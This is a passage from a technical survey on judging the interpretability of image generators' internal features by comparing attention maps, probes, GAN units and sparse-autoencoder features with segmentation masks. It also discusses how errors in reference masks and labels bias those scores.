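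*Seg4Diff* (2025) also finds large differences between layers. In SD3, the ninth layer's attention maps gave the best masks when averaged over heads, without further processing. Individual heads covered different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs, so a single head's map that matched the ears exactly would still have a low IoU with the reference mask for the whole bear.

The method reached a mean IoU of 89.2% on PascalVOC with SD3, 86.1% with SD3.5 and 83.1% with Flux. These scores are far higher than those in the previous table, but the test is easier. The prompt names only classes that are in the photograph, each position gets the highest-scoring name, and background pixels don't count. If the test works as described, every counted pixel in a photograph with a single class gets the correct label. On ADE20K, whose scenes contain many objects, the scores were 34.2%, 30.7% and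 23.9%.

*Seg4Diff* also ran SD3 with a prompt made only of padding tokens, which normally fill the unused space after the prompt. The tokens' attention maps still followed coherent regions, with different tokens marking different objects or parts. When matched to the reference masks, these maps had a mean IoU of 54.9% on PascalVOC. Padding has no meaning, so a token's map can follow an object closely even when the token doesn't name it.

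Other recent methods use the map as only one part of a segmenter. *RefAM* (2025) takes the highest point of the combined attention map and uses SAM to draw the mask around it. The IoU therefore depends on whether that point is in the right place and how well SAM draws outlines, but not on how far the attention extends. *MAVISEG* (2026) takes scores from either attention weights or attention outputs and combines them with the transformer's own image features. These additions help segmentation, but the more a method improves its maps afterwards, the less its score reflects the quality of the original maps.

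### Linear probes with labels from other models

A probe is trained to find a specific property, so it can use directions in the activations that no attention map would show. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) trained probes on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to separate the most eye-catching object in a picture from its background, and to estimate depth. The object's class doesn't matter for this task, but the same procedure would work for "dog" if the labels were masks of dogs.

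The researchers generated 1,000 images, using 15 steps for each. The models TRACER and MiDaS supplied masks of the salient object and depth maps, respectively. The researchers removed images that were offensive, visibly corrupted or without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and those where TRACER found no object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing. The scores therefore apply to images that the labelling models could handle.

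The probe multiplies the activation vector h at each position by a matrix W, enlarges the result to the size of the image, and picks the class with the higher score:

scores = enlarge(W h)

For the layers with a 16 × 16 grid, h has 1,280 numbers, so W has only 2,560 weights for the two classes. The same W applies at every position, so the probe cannot learn where objects usually are unless the activations encode position. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps.

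They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, also called F1, and depth with root mean square error, where lower is better. For a single mask, a Dice of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of 0.74.

| Activations | Object, step 5 (Dice) | Object, step 15 (Dice) | Depth, step 5 (error) | Depth, step 15 (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Its autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
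| Stable Diffusion with random weights | not reported | 0.30 at best | not reported | 0.95 at best |

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. The probe could outline the object at the second step, when TRACER found nothing in the decoded image because the image was still too noisy. MiDaS failed on a similar example until step 11. These comparisons favour the probe somewhat, since TRACER and MiDaS were trained on clean images. The autoencoder processes the same noisy latent as the generator and presumably has the same disadvantage.

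The network with random weights is a weak baseline for location. For a later experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The shifted masks still had a median Dice of 0.46 with the originals, because many of the objects are large. A clearly misplaced mask therefore scores higher than the random network. The probes score well above both, but an average mask would have been a harder baseline to beat.

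### Information, encoding and use

An earlier layer of a GAN determines the picture, and the picture determines the segmenter's mask m, so the layer's activations h determine m. A probe flexible enough to imitate the rest of the generator and the segmenter is therefore guaranteed to recover the mask, however the layer encodes the object. The mutual information I(h; m) equals H(m), its highest possible value, and scrambling the layer in any reversible way would not change it.

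The prompt and the starting noise together determine a diffusion model's picture if the sampler adds no new noise along the way. A strong enough probe could then predict the dog's mask from these two inputs alone, before the generator has computed anything, but it would only have learned to act as a second generator. A single layer doesn't determine the picture, because some information bypasses it, for example in the noisy image that passes from step to step.

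A probe is therefore informative because of its limits. Chen and colleagues used linear probes, few images and a network with random weights. That network probably preserves much of the information in its nearly finished input at step 15, yet the linear probe can't read the object from it. The difference between 0.30 and 0.85 suggests that training puts the outline into a form that a weighted sum can read. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't show that the generator uses the outline, so they ran interventions to test whether it does.

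Attention maps largely avoid this problem because nobody fits them to masks. Tang and colleagues justify testing the maps on segmentation by arguing that accurate maps should match the labels without training for the task. Helbling and colleagues call segmentation a natural way to judge the maps' accuracy, and argue that we learn less about the existing generator from methods that train a segmenter. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) also uses segmentation scores to compare the interpretability of recognition models' attention maps.

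The evidence that the maps locate the named object is convincing, since maps that need no training would not match thousands of human masks by chance. The method still involves some fitting, because Helbling and colleagues compared six ways of computing their maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, with scores from 29.7% to 71.0%, and kept the best. Choosing among six options is a very weak form of training, and the good results on PascalVOC suggest that the choice also works on other photographs. But it does favor maps that look like masks.

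A map can match the reference mask even if the generator doesn't use what the map shows. In ConceptAttention, the image tokens do not attend to the added concept vectors, so the map for "dog" cannot affect the picture. A good map shows that the image vectors on the dog resemble the model's vector for "dog", but later layers may not rely on that resemblance. Flux's own attention weights are part of the computation, but they segment less accurately than ConceptAttention's maps. Even a high attention weight may have little effect, because it multiplies the vector vⱼ, which can be short. There is some evidence that SD3 uses what its attention maps show, because blurring the attention in the layers that segment well visibly worsened the match between picture and prompt.

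Kong and colleagues compared attention with a measure of how much a word changes the model's predictions. For a word y, the rest of the prompt c and a pixel j, they compute

i_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c))_j²] dα

Here ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image x_α, and α is the noise level. The value is zero if the word makes no difference at that pixel. The researchers then removed words from the captions of photographs and regenerated the images. In one picture of a woman in a hospital, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, but removing the word changed almost nothing, because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. The information measure for "bed" was low. Across images, this measure predicted the size of the change much better than attention did.

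The information measure scored slightly lower than DAAM at segmentation, however, with a mean IoU of 33.6% against 35.4%. It highlights distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes and tusks, and leaves out much of the body. Kong and colleagues point out that a vapour trail can help to identify an airplane. Including the trail in a map would lower its IoU, even though the model may use the trail.

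## Errors in the reference masks and their effect on the score

Even a map that covers the airplane exactly loses IoU if the reference mask leaves out a wing. Random errors in the masks lower the scores of all good features. Systematic errors can also raise a score, or give a feature a name unrelated to the picture.

### Images unlike the segmenter's training data

Segmenters learn from photographs, and their labels can become meaningless on pictures that look very different. Bau and colleagues saw this with an older GAN, a WGAN-GP trained on bedrooms. Its images are distorted, and the segmenter labelled parts of them "sky", "ground" and "building". Some units matched these regions well enough to be named after them.

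A larger sample would not have removed these names, because a unit in a generator helps to draw the picture and so can cause the distortion that the segmenter mislabels. If a unit smears a pale patch across the wall whenever it is active, and the segmenter labels every such patch "sky", the unit and the "sky" mask will overlap in every image. This can't happen to a classifier tested on photographs, because its units don't affect the picture.

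Bau and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the units that are most active on unrealistic images. They had worked out a similar procedure to find units that cause visible flaws:

1. Generate 200,000 images and, for each unit, keep the 10,000 that activate it most.
2. Run these images and 50,000 real ones through Inception, an image classifier, and record a vector for each image.
3. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors in each set, and from these the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID):

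FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The FID is 0 if the two sets have the same mean and covariance. For the bedroom GAN, Bau and colleagues ignored the segmenter's labels for all units with an FID of 55 or more, which removed the names "sky", "ground" and "building".

The 10,000 images for a unit are never a typical sample, so even a good unit's images are some distance from the real ones, as measured by FID. Most units still scored well, and a few stood out. Bau and colleagues also picked by hand the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, with the most noticeable flaws. Ten of these were among the 20 units with the worst FID, compared with about one expected by chance. The filter is therefore useful, but it missed the other ten.

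The threshold of 55 doesn't carry over to other generators, and Bau and colleagues say it depends on the kind of images being modelled. In their test of hand-picked flawed units, the images that activated those units strongly had an FID of 43 and would have passed. The filter also removes only units and leaves the distorted images in the sample, where false "sky" pixels and missing bed pixels still affect the scores of the other units. False "sky" pixels are easy to notice in a bedroom, but they are harder to notice in the output of a text-to-image model, which can draw a sky in almost any picture.

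Another remedy is to retrain the reference model on images from the generator under study, because a model trained on one generator's images can fail on another's. Baker retrained two classifiers from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing objects and styles from image generators. One identifies the object in a picture and the other identifies the style. Both had learned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, while Baker's images came from SDXL-Turbo. On 100 of Baker's images, the released object classifier was right 91% of the time, but the released style classifier was right only 6% of the time, not much better than guessing among the benchmark's 50 styles. After retraining on SDXL-Turbo images, the object classifier was right 99% of the time and the style classifier 96%.

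Retraining a segmenter would take more work than retraining the classifiers. A prompt such as "A Birds image in Surrealism style" already contains both labels the classifiers need, but someone would have to outline the bird in each image to train the segmenter.

Drawing masks by hand may not be necessary for realistic images. CLIPSeg scored well against the hand-drawn masks that Tang and colleagues used for images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Swapping the nouns in the captions produced odd scenes but hardly lowered its score. Unusual content seems to reduce its accuracy less than distorted rendering does.

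### Objects without a name

A segmenter can also fail because it has no label for what a unit responds to. To find out how often this happens, Bau and colleagues compared the automatic names with human ones for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room GAN. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated a unit most, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Each unit received between five and nine descriptions, 3,728 in total. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if at least half of its descriptions used the same word. In a second round, raters judged whether the human and automatic names were accurate.

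| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| People agreed on a word | 201 of 512 |
| The segmenter also gave a confident name (IoU above 0.05) | 154 of 201 |
| The two names were the same word | 104 of 154 |
| Most raters accepted the automatic name | 149 of 154 |

Raters accepted the human word for all 201 units, so they must have accepted the 104 automatic names that were identical, along with 45 of the 50 that differed. Bau and colleagues describe most of the differences as slight shifts in specificity, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". Their third example, "curtain" for "window", is a different object in the same place. Raters who see only highlighted patches may accept either word. The masks could help distinguish the two, because a unit that follows curtains should have a higher IoU with curtains than with windows.

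People accepted 149 of the 154 automatic names they rated, or 97% (Bau and colleagues give 96%). This rate covers only units that people had already agreed on and that had a confident automatic name. The accepted names cover 74% of the 201 interpretable units. People didn't rate any names the segmenter gave to the other 311 units, and these names are probably less reliable, since people saw no clear common theme in those units.

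The segmenter did not confidently name the other 47 interpretable units. Some of them, like the unit for white letterbox bars, correspond to things missing from the segmenter's list of labels. The segmenter presumably labels the bars as various other things, so no single label fits the unit well.

Other units among the 47 may have a name on the list but poor masks, or activations too diffuse to reach the cutoff. Researchers could separate these causes by giving an open-vocabulary segmenter the word a person gave the unit and computing the IoU again. If the score rises well above the cutoff, the problem was the missing name or the old masks rather than diffuse activations. Bau and colleagues expected future segmenters to name more of these units. A tagger might not help, because it would first have to list the bars as an object in the picture.

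The five names were rejected because people had seen only the images that activate a unit most, which is a different sample from the one the automatic method used. One of the five is "ceiling", for the "sofa" unit, which is active mostly on ceilings. It counts as a failure of the automatic method, although it describes the unit's usual behaviour better than "sofa" does. The perfect result for the human words is also less impressive than it looks, because raters judged the words by the same strongly activating images that the words were based on.

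### How far a faulty mask can move the score

Tinaz and colleagues found that their reference masks were imperfect. With imperfect masks, even a feature that exactly matches an object's true outline scores less than 1, because its score is the IoU between the reference mask and that outline. If that IoU is 0.8, the feature scores 0.8, while a feature that matches the reference mask, errors included, scores 1.

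For imperfect features, the accuracy of the reference limits how far the measured score can be from the true one. Let F be the feature's region, R the reference mask and T the true outline, and let

m = IoU(F, R), the measured score
r = IoU(R, T), the accuracy of the reference
t = IoU(F, T), the true score

The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, like a distance between points:

1 − IoU(F, T) ≤ (1 − IoU(F, R)) + (1 − IoU(R, T))

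To see why, suppose all the pixels are put in random order, and consider the first pixel of each region. Two regions have the same first pixel exactly when the first pixel in their union also lies in their intersection. The probability of this is their IoU, so 1 − IoU is the probability that their first pixels differ. If the first pixels of F and T differ, then either those of F and R differ or those of R and T do. The probability that the first pixels of F and T differ is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities for the other two pairs.

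Applying the inequality to all three pairs gives

m + r − 1 ≤ t ≤ 1 − |r − m|

Tinaz and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their labelling chain. If it were 0.8, their mean IoU of 0.26 at the first step could correspond to a true score anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46. Two hypothetical objects show that both extremes are possible.

| | Reference too small | Reference too large |
|---|---|---|
| True object | 250 pixels | 80 pixels |
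| Reference mask | 200 of the object's pixels | all 80, plus 20 pixels of background |
| Accuracy of the reference | 200/250 = 0.8 | 80/100 = 0.8 |
| Feature's region | 65 pixels inside the reference and the 50 that it misses | 6 pixels of the object and the 20 of background |
| Measured score | 65/250 = 0.26 | 26/100 = 0.26 |
| True score | 115/250 = 0.46 | 6/100 = 0.06 |

These cases are extreme. In the first, the feature covers every object pixel that the reference misses but only a third of the object's other pixels. In the second, it covers exactly the background that the reference wrongly includes. The measured and true scores are much closer if the feature's region is spread evenly over the object. In the first case, if the feature covered 100 of the object's 250 pixels, 80 of them inside the reference, and 88 background pixels, the measured score would be 80/308 = 0.26 and the true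 score would be 100/338 = 0.30.

The inequality also holds for averages, as long as m, r and t are averages over the same objects. It becomes less useful as the reference masks get less accurate. With CLIPSeg's accuracy of 0.716 on generated images, a measured score of 0.26 is consistent with true scores from 0 to 0.54. The segmenter used for GANs has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects in photographs. If that were its accuracy on sofas, the living-room unit with a measured IoU of 0.29 could have a true score from 0 to 0.94. Its sofa masks are probably better than that, since sofas are large and common in living rooms, but narrowing the range would require an accuracy figure for sofas.

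Errors in the reference masks also affect comparisons between features. The bounds guarantee that one feature is truly better than another only if its measured score is higher by more than 2(1 − r), which is 0.4 for a reference with an accuracy of 0.8. Two interpretability methods rarely differ by that much. In practice, the ranking is usually more reliable than the bounds guarantee, because both methods are scored against the same faulty masks. It can still be wrong if one method's errors resemble the reference's errors more closely than the other's do.

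A small set of hand-drawn masks would remove most of the uncertainty. If the IoU has a standard deviation of 0.3 across objects, its mean over 200 outlined objects has a standard error of about 0.02. Researchers could compute the true score on this set and use the large automatic set to choose names. They would also learn r, and therefore how far to trust the automatic scores.

### Objects the detector misses

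Tinaz and colleagues dropped the nouns that their labelling chain hadn't detected, so the mean of 0.26 excludes objects that are in the picture but that the chain missed.

These objects are probably harder for the features too, since many of them are small. Suppose the chain finds 60% of the objects, in line with the rough estimate from its accuracy on photographs. If the features would have scored 0.10 on the rest, the mean for all objects would be

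0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.20

Without any assumption about the missed objects, the mean could be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.56.

*GAN Dissection*, by contrast, keeps an image in the sample when the segmenter misses an object, and counts the pixels of a missed sofa as "not sofa". If the segmenter misses sofas that make up 30% of the total sofa area, a perfect unit has an IoU of 0.7. Missed objects therefore make the score too low in this study, whereas they make it too high in a study that drops the image.

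When SAM 3 finds no object in an image, Baker's method leaves the image out of the feature ranking but still uses it for examples of "not this object" for the classifiers that decide how many features to keep. Baker uses 25 images per object, so if SAM 3 misses the object in two of them, about 8% of the positions on the object are mislabelled, assuming the object is the same size in every image.

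An empty mask doesn't show whether the detector missed the object or the generator never drew it. Someone has to look at the images to find out, but a sample is enough. If researchers check 100 dropped nouns and find the object in 70 of the pictures, they know the detector is the main problem. They can then outline the missed objects and score them separately. Even without this check, reporting the number of dropped nouns would show readers how much of the data the score leaves out.

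### Errors that the segmenter and the generator share

Errors that the feature and the reference mask share harm the evaluation most, because they raise the score. A segmenter and a generator trained on similar photographs might well make the same mistakes. For example, most photographs of boats show them on water, so a generator's "boat" feature might extend over the reflection below the hull, and a segmenter might include the reflection in its mask.

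Suppose a boat covers 100 pixels, and the feature and the mask both cover the boat plus the same 30 pixels of its reflection. The measured IoU is 1, although the feature's true score is 100/130 = 0.77. If the feature's 30 extra pixels were elsewhere, its true score would be the same, but its measured score would be 100/160 = 0.63. The measured score is therefore higher when the image generator and the model that produced the mask make the same error.

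A shared component could have a similar effect. Stable Diffusion v1.4 converts prompts into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIPSeg, which Tinaz and colleagues used to check where an object appeared, is also built on CLIP. If CLIP gives two words nearly the same vector, the generator may draw one thing when asked for the other, and CLIPSeg may label it as the object requested.

This argument is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it by using hand-drawn masks to find the background pixels that the reference wrongly includes. They could then compare how often the feature is active on those pixels and on other background pixels at the same distance from the object. Matching the distance matters because a coarse activation map spills over an object's edges anyway. If the feature is clearly more active on the wrongly included pixels, the two models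 share errors. Using a second segmenter takes less work than drawing masks by hand, but it is a weak check if that segmenter was trained on the same photographs as the first.

### Mistakes in human labels

People also make mistakes and disagree with each other. For 311 of the 512 units in the living-room GAN, fewer than half of the workers' descriptions shared a word. Many of those units may have no clear theme, but some workers may have used different words for the same thing, such as "couch" and "sofa".

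*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) found that such disagreement can make a benchmark useless. The researchers tested methods that describe units in words, including their own, Describe-and-Dissect, against MILANNOTATIONS, a collection in which three people described each unit. They chose 103 units of an image classifier for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. They then used three measures of text similarity to compare each method's descriptions with the human ones. As a baseline, they also gave every unit the same description, "depictions".

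| Similarity measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Human descriptions with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

Averaged over all layers, the constant answer "depictions" beat every method on all three measures. On two of them, it was closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions were to each other. Bai and colleagues explain that when the descriptions of a unit differ widely, the best answer is one general enough to be fairly close to all of them. In the last layer, however, Describe-and-Dissect did better than "depictions" on two of the three measures.

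Bai and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on this collection to judge descriptions. They had some interest in reaching that conclusion, since their own method came last on one measure, but the result for "depictions" is hard to dismiss. Although that result concerns written descriptions of a classifier's units and doesn't directly apply to masks, it is another reason to compare every score with a baseline that ignores the feature.

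Human labels can also be incomplete. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, wanted to know how often a unit in a scene classifier is active on images that don't contain the object it is named after. This requires complete labels, because a "building" unit that responds to an unlabelled building would appear to be wrong. They found the labels too incomplete even in ADE20K, which is known for its detailed annotations, so they had crowd workers add missing labels to 1,050 randomly chosen images.

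The results also depended strongly on the image collection. Two units named "building" were both active on 43.4% of the images not labelled as containing a building that Dalal and colleagues had collected through Google, but on only 11.5% of such images from ADE20K. Unlabelled buildings could explain part of this difference, since the search terms served as labels for the Google images. The collections also contain different scenes, and a unit named "buffet" was active on more of the images without a buffet label in ADE20K (40.1%) than in the Google collection (32.7%).

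Missing labels in ADE20K matter for generators because the segmenter in *GAN Dissection* was trained on that dataset. If annotators overlooked a painting and labelled its pixels as wall, the segmenter learned to treat such paintings as wall. Missing labels in the test images lower the segmenter's reported accuracy, because a correct mask for an unlabelled object counts as an error. Its low IoU on photographs may therefore understate how good its masks are.

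## Whether features correspond to named objects

Even if people drew perfect masks of every object, comparing them with features would rest on four assumptions:

1. A feature has one name.
2. It is active where the object with that name appears.
3. It is active there at the step when researchers record it.
4. The segmenter's words divide images in the same way as the generator does.

Any of these can be false for a feature with a clear meaning, and the feature may then get a low score or a wrong name.

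### Features that do not follow an object

Tinaz and colleagues inspected by eye the activation maps of the ten features with the highest average activation at each block and step, for several generated images. Most of these features covered a region with a single meaning, such as a face, a hat or the pavement. Some covered the whole picture roughly evenly, and others were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues give no counts, so the share of each kind is unknown. Ranking by average activation also favours features that cover much of the picture, so features for small objects probably rarely made the top ten.

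The table applies the rule of an IoU above 0.5 to such features, using an invented picture of a living room on a 16 × 16 grid. The wall fills the top nine rows (144 of 256 cells), the sofa covers 48 cells and the floor covers the other 64.

| What the feature follows | Active cells | Best match | IoU | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofas | 44 on the sofa, 4 on the floor | sofa | 44/52 = 0.85 | sofa |
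| Leather | all 48 on the sofa | sofa | 48/48 = 1 | sofa |
| A painting style | all 256 | wall | 144/256 = 0.56 | wall |
| The top edge of the picture | the top two rows (32) | wall | 32/144 = 0.22 | none |
| Shadows under furniture | 8 on the floor | floor | 8/64 = 0.13 | none |

The leather feature scores higher against the sofa mask than the sofa feature does, although "sofa" is the wrong name for the leather feature. The mask records only where the sofa is, so it can't distinguish a feature that responds to sofas from one that responds to leather. Pictures of fabric sofas and leather chairs would show the difference.

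The edge feature and the shadow feature both score too low to get a name. The shadow feature follows something real that the segmenter has no word for, whereas the edge feature is unrelated to what the picture shows. Researchers have to look at the images to tell the two cases apart. However, in an outdoor picture where the sky fills the top three rows, the edge feature's IoU with "sky" is 32/48 = 0.67, so it gets that name.

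Some of these kinds of feature differ in how their activation varies, which can be checked without masks. A style feature has nearly the same value all over one picture but differs between pictures. An edge feature varies within a picture but has nearly the same activation map in every picture. An object feature varies in both ways. Tinaz and colleagues used the comparison between pictures to find corner and edge features, searching for those whose activation at a given position changed least. The images that most strongly activated these features usually had no subject or visual property in common.

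Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the edge features are a by-product of training. If an SAE can't find enough meaningful features to reach the number allowed at each position, it may fill the remainder with directions that slightly reduce the error in a fixed part of the picture. Alternatively, the generator's own activations may contain information about position, which the SAE has recovered. Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs that allow 10 active features and others that allow 20, and comparing them could help distinguish the two explanations. If the edge features are fillers, the SAEs that allow 10 should have fewer of them.

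### The mask comes from the finished image

In a diffusion model, the activation map comes from one denoising step, but the mask comes from the final image. A poor match at t = 1 may mean the feature corresponds poorly to the object, or that the generator hasn't yet fixed the object's position.

The prompt and the starting noise can determine the layout before it is "settled" in the sense used here. The network may still have to compute most of the layout, and interventions at t = 1 can still move an object to another part of the picture.

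An unsettled layout limits the score of even a perfect feature. Suppose the activations at t = 1 narrow a dog's position to four equally likely places that don't overlap. A feature that marks one of them has an IoU of 1 in a quarter of the pictures and 0 in the rest, while a feature that marks all four has an IoU of 0.25 in every picture, so the mean is 0.25 either way. This is close to the 0.26 that Tinaz and colleagues measured at the first step, though that may well be a coincidence.

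A linear probe trained on the same activations, with the masks of the finished images as labels, could help separate the two explanations. If the probe located objects much better than the SAE features did, the activations would already contain the layout and the features would be missing it. If the probe did no better, the activations would probably not yet encode the layout linearly. Chen and colleagues' probes succeeded early in the same generator, but this doesn't settle the question because they did so at the second step, which is later than t = 1.

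The delay also affects names. A segmenter labels the object that a region shows in the finished picture, while an early feature may stand for something less specific. Suppose a feature at t = 1 is active wherever the generator is about to draw something tall and narrow. It will overlap a tree in one picture, a lamp post in another and a person in a third, and its dictionary entry will list all three. The entry will look incoherent even though the feature has one meaning. Names within an entry are less similar to each other at t = 1 than later, which is consistent with this explanation but also with early features simply being noisier.

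### One object, several features

When several features are active on the same region, they may describe it at different levels of detail. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, looked for relations of this kind in an SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder, which processes existing images and doesn't generate any. They call one feature the parent of another if it is nearly always active on the same patches:

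C(parent, child) = child's total activation on patches where both are active / child's total activation on all patches

For example, suppose a feature for turtle shells is active on 10 patches, and a feature for turtles is active on 30, including 9 of those 10. If all activations are equally strong, C is 9/10 = 0.9 with the turtle feature as the parent and 9/30 = 0.3 with the shell feature as the parent, so the turtle feature is the parent. If the turtle's mask consists of the same 30 patches, the shell feature has an IoU of only 9/31 = 0.29 with "turtle", even though it works as a shell feature should.

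To check the features themselves, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed about 1,000 of them to five raters each. The raters found more than half mostly or completely consistent. The researchers also computed each feature's highest IoU with any annotated object part. Because this favours features that match the parts annotators happened to choose, they added a score that needs no annotations. It measures whether the regions that a feature marks in different images have similar vectors in DINOv2, another image encoder. For a generator, the shadow feature in the table above could do well on a score of this kind, but not on one based on object masks.

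Features can also divide an object between them, each covering a piece. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this to the way SAEs learn. The usual training loss adds up a separate term for every patch i:

loss = Σᵢ (|hᵢ − ĥᵢ|² + λ R(zᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the activation vector, ĥᵢ is the SAE's reconstruction, zᵢ contains the feature strengths, and R penalises having too many active features. No term compares a patch with its neighbours, so shuffling all the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged. An SAE that describes a lawn with one feature on every patch gets no lower loss than one that switches between three features from patch to patch, if both reconstruct the activations equally well. But neighbouring patches depend on each other. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same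 number of random patches from the same image.

Mencattini and colleagues therefore changed the SAE. Their version describes each patch as the sum of two parts. One is a smooth part that it estimates from the neighbouring patches alone, and the other contains whatever is specific to the patch, such as a boundary or a small object. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the smooth parts sᵢ and sⱼ of neighbouring patches:

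penalty = (μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|²

The weights wᵢⱼ are zero for patches that are not neighbours. A similar term for the patch-specific parts favours contrast instead. On synthetic data with known concepts, the new SAE recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings.

They then trained both versions on DINOv2 activations for photographs from ADE20K and compared them with the human masks. For each class, they took the feature with the best F1 and divided its score by that of a linear probe. This corrects for how much information about the class a probe can read from the activations. The same correction would help at the early steps of a diffusion model. With SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per patch, the new version raised normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4 and region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9. Region coherence measures whether patches in the same segment have more similar features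 than equally distant patches in different segments. But the new SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially their fine detail.

ADE20K's masks are mostly connected regions, so an SAE designed to produce connected features has an advantage on them regardless of how the encoder organises the image. The synthetic data also had spatial structure built in. The result is good evidence that ordinary SAEs break up concepts that extend over a region, but weaker evidence that the encoder represents an image as a set of such regions.

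The study doesn't cover generators, but its argument about the loss applies to them because Tinaz and colleagues also trained their SAEs on each grid position separately. Suppose a sofa covers 40 cells, and three features divide it into pieces of 20, 12 and 8 cells. Their IoUs with the sofa are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No feature gets the name "sofa" because none has an IoU above 0.5, even though together the three cover exactly the sofa's cells.

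### Matching groups of features to a label

The obvious remedy is to compare the object with a group of features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this on SAEs for two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. They used labels for whole images instead of masks, such as "striped belly" for photographs of birds or "umbrella" for scenes from COCO. Their procedure builds a group step by step:

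1. Choose the feature whose active images best match the images with the label.
2. Remove the images that this feature covers from the target.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining images, and add it to the group.
4. Stop after three features, or earlier if a new feature no longer improves the group's F1.

A group of features counts as active on an image if any of its features is active. Groups matched the labels better than single features did for all four types of SAE in the study. But they still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the features recovered only part of the encoder's information about each label.

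Joining features with "or" helps when each feature covers some of the birds with striped bellies. It doesn't help with the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the method, where one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies. A group active on stripes or bellies would include striped wings and plain bellies. Finding a striped belly requires both features to be active, so a complete search would also have to allow "and".

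A larger SAE offers more features to choose from, which raises the score by chance. Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with untrained SAEs, whose scores also rose with size. They subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score.

They also tested whether the matched features react to the right thing. Using an image editor, they made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off:

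score = average change of the group for the added attribute − average change of the group for the removed attribute

A perfect set of matches would score 2. The COCO pictures only had objects removed, so for them the first term is zero and the maximum is 1.

SAEs that matched the labels better didn't always have higher reaction scores. In one type of SAE trained on the birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the reaction score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the two scores were almost unrelated across SAEs when Klotz and colleagues matched groups, and negatively related when they matched single features. A feature can evidently match "umbrella" across thousands of photographs because it responds to rain or crowds. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. They add that the quality and detail of the annotations limit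 both scores.

A mask would rule out some of these false matches, since a feature that is active on wet pavement doesn't overlap the umbrella. It can't rule out a feature that represents another property of the umbrella's pixels. The paired pictures have no direct equivalent for a generator, because its image is an output rather than an input. Researchers could instead change one word of the prompt, but this often changes the rest of the picture too.

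### One feature, several objects

A single feature may also need several names. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by combining the names with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, with 1,105 names from ADE20K. One unit got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes water that isn't blue.

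OR is useful when annotators use several names for something that the network treats as one. Suppose a feature covers all water, and annotators labelled half the pixels "water" and the other half "river". With pooled images, its IoU is 0.5 with either name and 1 with "water OR river". Network Dissection labelled another unit in the same classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When labels could contain up to ten names, the IoU rose to 0.17, and the label was a list of sports fields, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

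Like Mu and Andreas's combined labels, an entry in Tinaz and colleagues' concept dictionary can contain several names. One entry contains "lawn", "golf course", "grass" and "football field", which could all be names for short grass. Tinaz and colleagues add each name separately, whereas Mu and Andreas score the combined label as a whole. A dictionary entry also can't exclude anything, so it can't express "water, unless it is blue".

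Increasing the maximum label length from one name to ten raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this increase is expected for any unit, even one with a random map, because the search can always keep the shorter label if the longer one is worse.

The labels also help to distinguish a broad meaning from a mixture. Mu and Andreas examined the labels of 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination, and that 31% were active on at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units fall into three groups:

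| Kind of label | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | various kinds of towers |
| Unrelated words for things that look alike | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| A narrower version of a named thing | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

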